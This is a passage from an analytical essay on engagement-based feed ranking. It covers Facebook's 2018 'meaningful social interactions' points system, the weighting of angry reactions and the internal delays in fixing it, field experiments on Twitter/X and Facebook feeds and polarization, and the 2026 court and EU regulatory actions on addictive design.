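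Most of what outsiders know about this change comes from more than 1,300 internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues have published many of them in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*. Haugen had worked on the company's civic integrity team, so the collection probably contains more about harm than a random sample of company documents would.

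### Two reasons for the change

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favor posts from friends, family and groups over posts from businesses, brands and media. Nieman Lab's *Facebook drastically changes News Feed to make it "good for people"* (2018) quotes his complaint that watching video or reading news is too often "just a passive experience." A month earlier, Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017) had described research linking health and happiness to strong relationships. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook after the change and presented this as a sacrifice for their well-being.

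Facebook also had a commercial reason for the change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares fell during 2017, that people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and that managers feared users would eventually leave. Staff studied the decline and never established its cause, but suspected that professionally made video was crowding out posts by ordinary people.

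Both were reasons to increase interaction, but they could lead to different weights. A company concerned only with well-being would give the most points to the interactions people value most, while a company trying to stop the decline would give the most to whatever gets people to post again.

### How the points worked

Staff had little more than a month to set the weights, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the documents. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and combined the answers with data on users' behavior. These were the points for the first half of 2018:

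| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji (love, haha, wow, sad or angry) | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 (Metz); 5 or 30 depending on the reply (Hagey and Horwitz) |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

To count as significant, a comment needed at least five different words or similar units of text. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were, multiplying them by 0.5 if the people only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

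Suppose a holiday photo gets 60 likes and two significant comments, which makes 60 + 60 = 120 points. A political post gets 10 likes, 10 angry reactions and six significant comments from people arguing, which makes 10 + 50 + 180 = 240. (The counts are invented, and we assume that interactions between friends count in full.) If the people arguing are the author's friends, the political post gets twice as many points as the photo. If they are strangers to the author, their comments earn only 54 points and the post's total falls to 114, slightly below the photo's. The multiplier reduced the reward for quarrels between strangers, but quarrels between friends still earned full points because a six-word insult counted as much as a kind remark of the same length.

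Some of these weights conflicted with the survey results. People cared more about who they were interacting with than about the type of interaction. Many also placed little value on having their posts reshared, which they saw as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Yet a reshare with a few words of comment was worth 30 points. Staff had also analyzed experiments that gave some people's posts slightly more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts those people would write. That method identifies the feedback that keeps people posting, so the weights reflected both well-being and the commercial aim.

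The ranking formula used predictions of these interactions. One prediction, "downstream MSI," estimated the interactions that would occur further down a chain of reshares. If Ana's uncle shares an article, the system can estimate whether Ana will comment on it, and how many comments and shares would follow if she passed it on to her friends and they passed it on to theirs. With downstream MSI in the formula, the article could rise in Ana's feed because other people were likely to react to it.

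### What Facebook measured

The change served Facebook's commercial goals. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz say time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But Metz cites an internal note from November 2019 that lists revenue and time spent looking at the News Feed among the metrics that rose during 2018. The two accounts may cover different periods or different parts of the app. If the note is right about the feed, Facebook did not sacrifice users' time there in the way Zuckerberg had described.

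The effect on users' satisfaction was tiny. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 test against a holdout, in which the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 percent. For illustration, if 20,000 out of 100,000 people would have given the top answer without the new ranking, 100 more would give it with the new ranking. Other large samples showed barely significant or non-significant effects on whether people were satisfied with the feed and found it relevant.

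Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had the new ranking with a six-month holdout. The survey found no difference in general well-being, which Facebook had said the change was meant to improve. Feed ranking is a small part of most people's lives, so the survey could have missed a small benefit or harm.

When Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse. This doesn't necessarily contradict the holdout result, because feeds can get worse over time for reasons that affect both groups. The new ranking could itself be one of those reasons, since users in the holdout still saw posts from publishers and politicians who were writing for the new formula. If those posts became angrier, both groups saw angrier posts, and comparing the groups would miss that part of the effect. The 2020 election-period experiments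 in the next section have the same limitation.

### Complaints about outrage

In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that divisive posts were doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while posts about animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to make bad content. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of the year, so he also had a business reason to dislike the new ranking.

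Facebook's staff found some support for his complaint. In November 2018 a researcher reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. This is only a correlation, since alarming news might attract both clicks and negative comments under any ranking. Still, it shows that publishers had something to gain from posts that upset people. The researcher compared the feed to fast food and warned that some publishers would exploit this in ways that harmed their readers.

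Political parties described the same incentive. In an April 2019 internal report, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of the new ranking. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Parties have an obvious interest in blaming Facebook for their own attacks, but the complaints came from several countries and matched what publishers were saying.

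Constella Intelligence, a digital risk company, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics and society in Spain rose 43 percent in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017. This figure is harder to interpret because the conflict over Catalonia could explain much of the rise.

Milli and colleagues' model treats the value of each item as fixed, so it doesn't account for publishers changing what they post, as the Polish party says it did. If so, users who never commented or shared would also have seen more negative posts.

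Facebook rejected the idea that a ranking change had caused the world's divisions. Andy Stone, a spokesman, cited research showing that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that the company had a team to find and reduce such problems. Another spokesperson told CNN that the 2018 change was not a "sea change," because ranking had already used likes, comments and shares. The spokesperson also said Facebook had run three tests before launch.

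### The angry reaction

Facebook had been giving emoji reactions extra weight since 2017. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, trace the weight of the angry reaction through internal documents:

| Date | Value in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 |

Facebook initially gave all five emoji reactions, including "angry", the same weight, reasoning that choosing one took more effort than tapping "like" and showed a stronger emotional response. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticizes Merrill and Oremus for concentrating on anger when the weight applied to all five. But the equal weights were part of the fault, because people used the reactions for different purposes. Zuckerberg encouraged users to click "angry" on posts they disliked, and when they did, the ranking system showed them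 more posts of that kind.

A staff member had warned early on that favoring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on posts with political or health misinformation and on other harmful posts. Angry reactions were rare overall, at 429 million a week compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, they would have added only about 2 billion points to the 63 billion from likes. The weight mattered because these reactions were concentrated on a small number of harmful posts, which a total for the whole platform would not show.

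In July 2019, staff proposed lowering the weights of some reactions, but the company dropped the plan for a worldwide change at the last minute. A staff member later explained that the company had been cautious about treating emotions differently. Others had argued that anger is a basic human emotion and that posts that provoke it may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. These are reasonable objections to penalizing anger, but weaker reasons for giving it four times the weight of a like.

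Further research found that people consistently disliked receiving angry reactions to their own posts. Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5 likes in 2020, then set anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. Metz quotes a planning document from that July in which staff asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

After the change, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. But the company was adjusting other weights at about the same time. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each and which people had used to push posts up the feed. The change to the angry reaction may therefore not explain all of the improvement.

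Facebook's attempts to demote harmful posts also failed when a post's score was very high. A demotion might halve the score, which was enough for an average post with a few hundred points. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Halving a score that high still left the post at the top of the feed.

### Comments and shares on political posts

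In April 2019, another data scientist proposed limiting the spread of posts to people who were neither friends nor followers of the original author. Staff later focused on the downstream prediction. Tests showed that reducing its influence on civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend the fix to other kinds of posts. In her account of the meeting, written in April 2020, he was open to testing but set a condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI counts comments and reshares whatever their content, so a fix that prevents angry comments lowers MSI even if nobody misses them. Under Zuckerberg's condition, a fix for the flaws in MSI could be blocked because it lowered MSI too much.

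Limiting the repair to civic and health posts was also difficult because Facebook needed software to recognize them. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal plan, describes a one-month test in countries where the company saw a risk of violence. Because the software missed many political posts in those countries, staff would remove the downstream prediction from every post. They would track misinformation, inflammatory content, MSI and sessions (the number of times people opened Facebook).

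The company went further after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, when it was under criticism and its surveys showed that users wanted less politics. Stepanov and Gupta announced tests that February in *Political Content in Feeds* (2021). In August they added that Facebook was putting less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts, and more on predicted negative feedback. Cunningham and colleagues quote a more definite description, in which the company removed all the weight it had given to predicted comments and shares for these posts. Backstrom explained that for sensitive subjects the drawbacks of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits.

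Facebook applied the change worldwide in July 2022. People in the tests had reported seeing less content they did not find valuable. The company estimates that political posts make up only about 3 percent of what people see, so the change left most of the feed unchanged.

### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

Facebook also surveyed users on whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world," so users could mark down a post even if they had enjoyed it. According to Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated "bad for the world."

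Staff trained a model to predict that answer and used it to demote posts. The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people opened Facebook less often. Staff then tried a version that demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. It left more of the objectionable posts in feeds but had no measurable effect on sessions or time spent, and the company approved it.

Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said the company never makes a feed change solely because of its effect on time spent, but the staff summary gives the fall in sessions as the reason for trying a different approach. Both can be true, since the fall in sessions could have ruled out the stronger version without being the only consideration.

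Cunningham and colleagues report former employees' claims that Facebook chose the wording of its survey question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Demoting posts causes less controversy if a company can point to users' own judgments. But if staff picked the question partly for the answers it would produce, the survey is less independent of their views than it appears.

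### A holdout with fewer quality terms

The fall in sessions might not have lasted. Facebook had evidence from another experiment that such a change can have opposite effects in the short and long term. In that experiment, it gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms, the parts that lower the score of poor content. Removing the terms for clickbait and for pages built mainly to show ads had the largest effect.

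After one month, people with the lower-quality feed were more active by most measures, and their impressions were up about 0.4 percent. After two years, they were less active than other users. A launch test of a few weeks would have favored removing the quality terms, even though they raised the company's own activity figures in the long run. YouTube's experience with tabloid-style videos was similar, but the Facebook result is more persuasive because it came from a randomized comparison over a much longer period.

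This is still one experiment, and Cunningham and colleagues do not give the size of the later decline. Clickbait disappoints people quickly, so they may tire of it sooner than of political arguments. We therefore can't infer from this result whether the stronger "bad for the world" model would eventually have proved worthwhile. Facebook would have had to run that model for much longer to find out. Such long tests are unusual. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, most platforms run no holdouts longer than a business quarter.

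### From warning to repair

We can estimate from the documents how long several repairs took. The warnings in this table are the earliest with a clear date, so the real delays may have been longer.

| Fault | Dated internal warning | Repair | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily use fell among Android users in India | April 2018 | Less MSI and more video in 11 countries, by September 2018 | About 5 months |
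| Harmful posts spread through reshares | April 2019 | Downstream prediction removed for civic and health posts, spring 2020 | About 1 year |
| Angry reactions promoted harmful posts | By April 2019 | Weight set to zero, September 2020 | About 17 months |
| Negativity attracted engagement | November 2018 | Predicted comments and shares removed for political posts, in tests from August 2021 and worldwide in July 2022 | 33 to 44 months |

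Facebook responded fastest to the loss of daily users. That was probably also the easiest problem to fix, since staff could see it in a metric they already tracked and could correct it by recommending more video. Still, the company had shown it could revise the objective country by country within months.

In the other cases, part of the delay was the time it took to detect the problem. The memo on outrage came ten months after the launch of MSI, and in those months daily use and interactions were rising while the holdout surveys showed little change. The problem with the angry reaction took longer to establish. Research confirmed the early suspicion about two years after Facebook first gave the reaction extra weight. Facebook learned about publishers' and parties' incentives partly from their complaints, which provided feedback that neither ranking data nor user surveys would have supplied.

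After Facebook detected the two problems, it delayed fixing them for different reasons. With the angry reaction, staff disagreed about whether the company should judge emotions at all, and the eventual fix did not reduce activity. With downstream MSI, Facebook already had test results showing that a fix helped, but Zuckerberg would not accept a material loss of interactions. This is the clearest case of Facebook being unwilling to act, although the evidence for Zuckerberg's position is Stepanov's summary of what he said.

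Politics slowed other proposals. People familiar with the discussions told Roose and colleagues that policy executives had blocked or narrowed two features because the features would mostly affect right-wing publishers or the people who shared their stories. Guy Rosen, who ran the integrity division, disputed this and said the features had practical faults. Joel Kaplan, Facebook's head of public policy, told The Wall Street Journal (2020) that he had vetted proposals to bring rigor to the process and look for unintended consequences. Ordinary testing also caused some of the delay, such as the 11 months of trials and surveys before the political change went worldwide.

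Silver and Sutton expect signs of human concern to lead to changes in an agent's reward before serious harm occurs. At Facebook, such signs reached the people who controlled the reward, but those people took one to four years to change it.

### Facebook's objectives since 2022

According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted on Election Law Blog, Meta considered ending all recommendations of political content, its most aggressive option, but backed away. In April 2023, Stepanov and Gupta wrote that Facebook was continuing to base its ranking of political content less on engagement and more on surveys about what people found informative, meaningful or worth their time.

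The company then switched its default from limiting political content to allowing it. In September 2024 it introduced a setting that let users see more political content than the default. Meta announced a new approach in January 2025, and by May it was describing the setting as a way to see less. This change concerned the amount of politics in the feed, and Stepanov and Gupta do not say that predicted comments and shares regained their old weight.

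Short video has its own formula, which as of June 2026 included predictions of how much people will watch and how they will answer surveys. In 2018, Zuckerberg presented MSI as a way to get people to spend less time passively watching video.

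## Does ranking by engagement harm users, and how strong is the evidence?

The evidence on YouTube and Facebook came mostly from inside the companies. Outside researchers have also tested ranked feeds by surveying people about the posts they see and by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users for weeks or months.

Critics blame engagement ranking for several harms. It may fill feeds with posts that users, when asked, say they do not want. It may shift political attitudes, which also affects people who never use the platform. And users may become unhappier, or unable to stop scrolling, without blaming the feed or telling anyone. Evidence for one of these harms is not evidence for the others, because a person can enjoy a feed that makes them more hostile to their neighbors, or dislike one that does them no lasting damage.

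Any claim of harm also needs a comparison. Most researchers compare the ranked feed with a chronological feed, which orders posts by time and usually contains only posts from accounts the user follows. Ranking still influences the chronological feed, because users may have found some of those accounts through earlier recommendations and the people who post still want their posts to do well in ranked feeds.

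### What Twitter users said about their tweets

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked 806 Twitter users about the tweets the platform had picked for them. The participants lived in the United States, used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their ranked feed and hid the page so they could not read the tweets in advance. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed, then mixed the two sets in random order. For every tweet, participants judged whether it was political, how far left or right it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other political side and what emotions its author expressed. They also reported how it made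 them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table shows how much the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation here describes how much scores vary among the chronological tweets. If the scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 would move a tweet from the middle of the chronological scores to about the 59th percentile, and 0.47 would move it to about the 68th.

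| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
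| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The last two rows show whether people got what they said they wanted. They slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so the audit does not support the claim that users generally dislike what engagement ranking shows them. But they valued the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so the ranking was succeeding by that measure.

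Readers of the ranked feed felt happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms keep the formulas that bring people back, and good moods should do that. YouTube had made a similar assumption about watch time.

The audit is strong evidence about the content of the feed. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand, which left them less room to pick out striking results. They found a similar pattern when they used judgments from GPT-4, a language model, in place of the participants' own. But the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, with 53 percent aged 18 to 34 against 33 percent in a national survey. Participants also had to consider every tweet, whereas they would normally scroll past many.

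The figures describe Twitter in February 2023. Its formula predicted ten kinds of engagement that April, and the version X released in May 2026 predicts fifteen, so today's feed may not produce the same differences.

### A feed rebuilt from users' answers

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a new feed for each person. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want to. The new feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets from the roughly twenty that the person had rated, with ties broken at random.

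This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than Twitter's ranked feed, and readers' own feelings changed in the same direction. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost all of that drop came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds. A platform that ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see might therefore give them a calmer but more one-sided feed.

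Agan and colleagues had found the opposite on Facebook for groups defined by race and religion. There, ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them less. To explain the conflict, Milli and colleagues suggest that favoring one's own race or religion may be mostly a reflex, which people correct when they stop to think, while many people favor their own political side even on reflection.

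With only three possible scores, many tweets tie. For example, if a person says yes to 14 of 20 tweets (an invented number), four of the 14 have to be dropped. Milli and colleagues tried dropping the hostile ones first instead of choosing at random. This small change greatly reduced the number of hostile tweets people saw without showing them more from their own side.

This part of the work was exploratory, and nobody used the new feed in daily life. The pool also contained only about twenty tweets, and Twitter's engagement formula had chosen about half of them. People might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them.

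### Switching the ranking off and on

The audit recorded how people felt immediately after reading a tweet. To find out whether ranked feeds have lasting effects on attitudes, researchers have to change people's feeds and measure their attitudes later.

During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for up to three months. Time spent fell by about 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram, and people saw more content from untrustworthy sources. The study found no significant change in political attitudes or in affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one. If engagement ranking had been making people steadily more hostile, three months without it should have helped at least a little, unless its effects persist after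 people stop using it.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility by switching some users from X's ranked feed to its chronological one and others the opposite way. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the two feeds, and about three quarters of the participants had been using the ranked one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. X did not take part in the study.

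The table compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. The units are again standard deviations, and only the two figures marked with an asterisk are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12* | +0.02 |
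| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

People's attitudes didn't change when the ranking was switched off, which matches the results from Facebook and Instagram, but switching it on moved opinions to the right. For example, 25 percent of those who moved to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

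Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed people more posts by political activists and less than half as many posts by news organizations. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so these follows still affect what people see after the ranking is turned off. At the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed would have contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

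This undermines the most reassuring reading of the 2020 result, because a feed can influence people even if turning it off later has no measurable effect. The explanation is still uncertain, since people who had chosen a chronological feed may have differed from other users in ways that made them react more strongly to a ranked one. Gauthier and colleagues got the same result after adjusting for age, education and other known characteristics, but could not adjust for personality.

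It is also unclear how much engagement ranking was responsible. The ranked posts had about five times as many likes as the chronological ones, as expected if the formula favors engagement. But X's owner could also have favored some content for other reasons, and Gauthier and colleagues warn that their results depend on the owner's preferences. However, an earlier study they cite found that Twitter's ranking already favored right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. The change in users' political opinions was a side effect they had not asked for and probably did not notice, but such a change is not harmful in itself.

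### Changing what the ranking favors

Switching from a ranked feed to a chronological one may have little effect on polarization partly because the two feeds are so similar. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, 50 percent of posts in the ranked feed were political, compared with 47 percent in the chronological feed, so someone who turns ranking off still sees many political posts.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested a much larger change. A browser extension rearranged people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model scored each political post on eight features, such as animosity toward the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and the researchers treated a post with at least four of them as polarizing. These posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. For one group, the extension moved them far down the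 page, so people saw 91 percent fewer of them. For another group, it added more polarizing posts. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 people and altered feeds for only seven days. People who saw fewer polarizing posts became 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 0-to-100 scale, and people who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare this to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. The range of error is wide, from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the first group, but the opposite movement in the second group makes a chance result less likely. Most participants noticed no change in their feeds, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

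This shows that the content of a feed can affect polarization. Engagement ranking is to blame only if it promotes such content, and the evidence for that is mixed. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but polarizing political posts got no more than moderate ones. In the Twitter audit, however, the ranked political tweets expressed much more anger than the chronological ones. Anger differs from the features that Piccardi and colleagues measured, and X may have changed its ranking formula in the year and a half between the two studies.

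Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether such improvements last. They point out that earlier experiments with Meta had also removed reshared posts or demoted like-minded sources, without any effect on polarization. Their own browser extension altered feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at once for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to an unaltered feed or to one of five new rankings:

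- one that raised posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
- one that did the same and also lowered insults and moral outrage;
- one that added posts in which liberals or conservatives defied the stereotype of their side;
- one that replaced political posts with others likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats;
- one that added news from 95 credible sources of varied political leanings.

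On average, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other by 1.5 degrees. The effect on the researchers' main index of polarization was only 0.027 standard deviations, about a ninth of the audit's difference in tweet partisanship, though the audit's figure describes tweets rather than people. The ranking that lowered outrage and the one that added news had significant effects on their own. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

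People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. These figures cover only desktop computers, because the extension could not alter phone apps. They still suggest that X could have shown people a less divisive feed without reducing the time they spent on it.

Participants with new rankings reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms than the control group, by 0.038 standard deviations. The news ranking, which reduced polarization the most, also had the worst effect on reported experience. Stray and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that bad news is unpleasant, and that the added posts may have pushed out posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. An outer loop of the kind Silver and Sutton propose would have rejected the news ranking if these reports had been its only feedback, whatever the benefit to society.

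### Recommendations and extreme videos on YouTube

Many people have suspected YouTube of leading viewers down "rabbit holes," in which each recommendation is a little more extreme than the last. Later studies gave this idea less support than its popularity would suggest. Milli and colleagues summarize these studies as showing that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites, which suggests that they already wanted such videos. In one of the studies, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) found that the viewers who arrived by these routes were already resentful. Gauthier and colleagues report that studies of YouTube and Google's search engine found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see ever more of what they already believe.

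These findings are evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommender turns ordinary viewers into extremists, but recommendations could still play a part. A viewer may subscribe to a channel because YouTube once recommended it, and an audit would then record later visits as coming from the subscription. Ranking had this kind of effect on X, where seven weeks of ranked posts changed which accounts people followed. To rule it out on YouTube, researchers would have to record how each subscription began.

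YouTube started to demote borderline videos in January 2019, so a study with later data describes a system that YouTube had already tried to repair, and it cannot show whether critics were right about the earlier one. Sample size also limits the evidence. Even if recommendations moved only one viewer in a thousand toward extremism, that would be a million people for every billion viewers, but only a few people in a sample of a few thousand.

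### Well-being and compulsive use

A feed can affect people's mood while they read it. In an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people rated their emotions when questions appeared in their feed. On a scale of 0 to 100, those who saw fewer polarizing posts rated their anger about 5 points lower than their control group did, and their sadness about 4 points lower. Those who saw more of these posts gave correspondingly higher ratings. When the researchers asked again after the experiment, neither group differed from its control group.

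Experiments that looked for lasting effects on well-being have found none. Seven weeks on or off X's ranked feed made no significant difference, and neither did six months of the alternative rankings. Facebook's internal survey of 100,000 people had the same result. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues repeatedly asked people how they felt and found their well-being was lower around the times they used Twitter. But the study did not assign anyone to use Twitter, and people may turn to it when they already feel bad.

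These results make it unlikely that engagement ranking greatly harms adults' well-being on average, compared with the alternatives the researchers tried. They are much weaker evidence about compulsive use. A survey of life satisfaction doesn't measure whether people have lost sleep or have tried to stop and failed. The comparison groups also kept the same apps with the same endless supply of posts, so if that endless supply causes harm, it would affect both groups and not show up as a difference between them.

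The experiments studied adults, but most of the public argument is about teenagers and children. They cannot substitute for an experiment on young people, in which researchers could turn off some features for randomly chosen teenagers and measure their sleep and symptoms of depression a year later. So far, the best-known conclusions about young people have come from courts and regulators.

### What the courts and regulators have decided

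The Los Angeles trial in which Cristos Goodrow testified about YouTube's watch-time target ended in March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. The jury found that negligence by YouTube and Meta was a substantial factor in causing her harm, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused to order a new trial, and both companies appealed in July.

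No other jury has yet ruled on a case of this kind in Los Angeles. According to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026), two more teenagers whose cases were due for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies. Jury selection for a second trial began in late October, with plaintiffs aged 16 and 18 who said they had started using YouTube as early as age 3. TikTok, YouTube and Meta had all settled with both plaintiffs by October 30. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled on November 2, which left no company for the jury to judge. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending.

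State governments have obtained far larger sums. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to end a trial and settle claims by 47 states, and to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Claims Journal later put the total at up to $18 billion, for settlements with nearly every state and territory. Also in August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harms to young people, according to Scripps News' *Court orders Meta to pay $567 million to address kids' mental health* (2026). A separate $25 billion penalty in New Mexico concerned what Meta told Facebook users about privacy and hate speech, not compulsive use.

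In February 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the European Union's Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms responsible for the risks their services create. The Commission reasoned that a feed that keeps rewarding users with new videos can put them into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, could be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue. TikTok called the findings false and said it would challenge them.

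In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings on Facebook and Instagram, and told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face a fine of up to $12 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*). In November the EU told TikTok to change its "For You" feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*).

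None of these decisions measures how much harm engagement ranking causes. The Los Angeles jury considered evidence about one woman's life and the companies' conduct, and because the case was civil, it had to decide only what was more likely than not. A causal estimate gives the average change that a different design would bring about across a whole group, with a margin of error. If autoplay seriously harmed one teenager in a hundred and had no effect on the rest, a jury could correctly find for that teenager, and a study could correctly report an average effect close to zero.

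Settlements are weaker evidence than the verdict, since a company may pay to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. A preliminary finding under the Digital Services Act could still change, and the law covers the risk of harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the law makes platforms responsible for "the effects they can have on their users," so a regulator can apply it without measuring how many people a design has harmed.

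The cases also concern more than ranking, and a verdict on the whole design does not show how much of the harm came from the order of the posts. US law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiff's lawyers in Los Angeles concentrated on features such as autoplay. Autoplay and infinite scroll could keep people on an app even if it showed posts in chronological order. A company that ranks by watch time has an obvious reason to add these features, and they would do well in its launch tests for the same reason that engaging videos rank highly.

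### What experiments on individual users can miss

Like Facebook's holdout surveys, experiments on individual feeds miss any change in what publishers write, because both groups see it. Suppose angrier writing raises every reader's hostility by 3 points, and ranking by engagement raises it by 1 more. The experiment would compare a 4-point rise among readers of the ranked feed with a 3-point rise among readers of the chronological feed, and measure an effect of 1 point. Complaints from publishers and political parties after Facebook's 2018 change suggest that the effect of changes in writing can be important, but no experiment has measured it.

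Users also influence one another. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had become less polarized went on to like and share less polarizing posts, which would then reach others. They expect a new ranking to do more good if a platform adopts it for everyone, both because of this effect and because creators would adapt to it. That is reasonable, though creators might instead learn to imitate the features that the new formula ranks highly. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that tried to observe this sort of feedback directly. Rankings that were both personalized and responsive to engagement increased polarization among the audience and the consumption of ideologically extreme items. An experiment on a real platform with a fixed supply of posts would miss much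 of this process.

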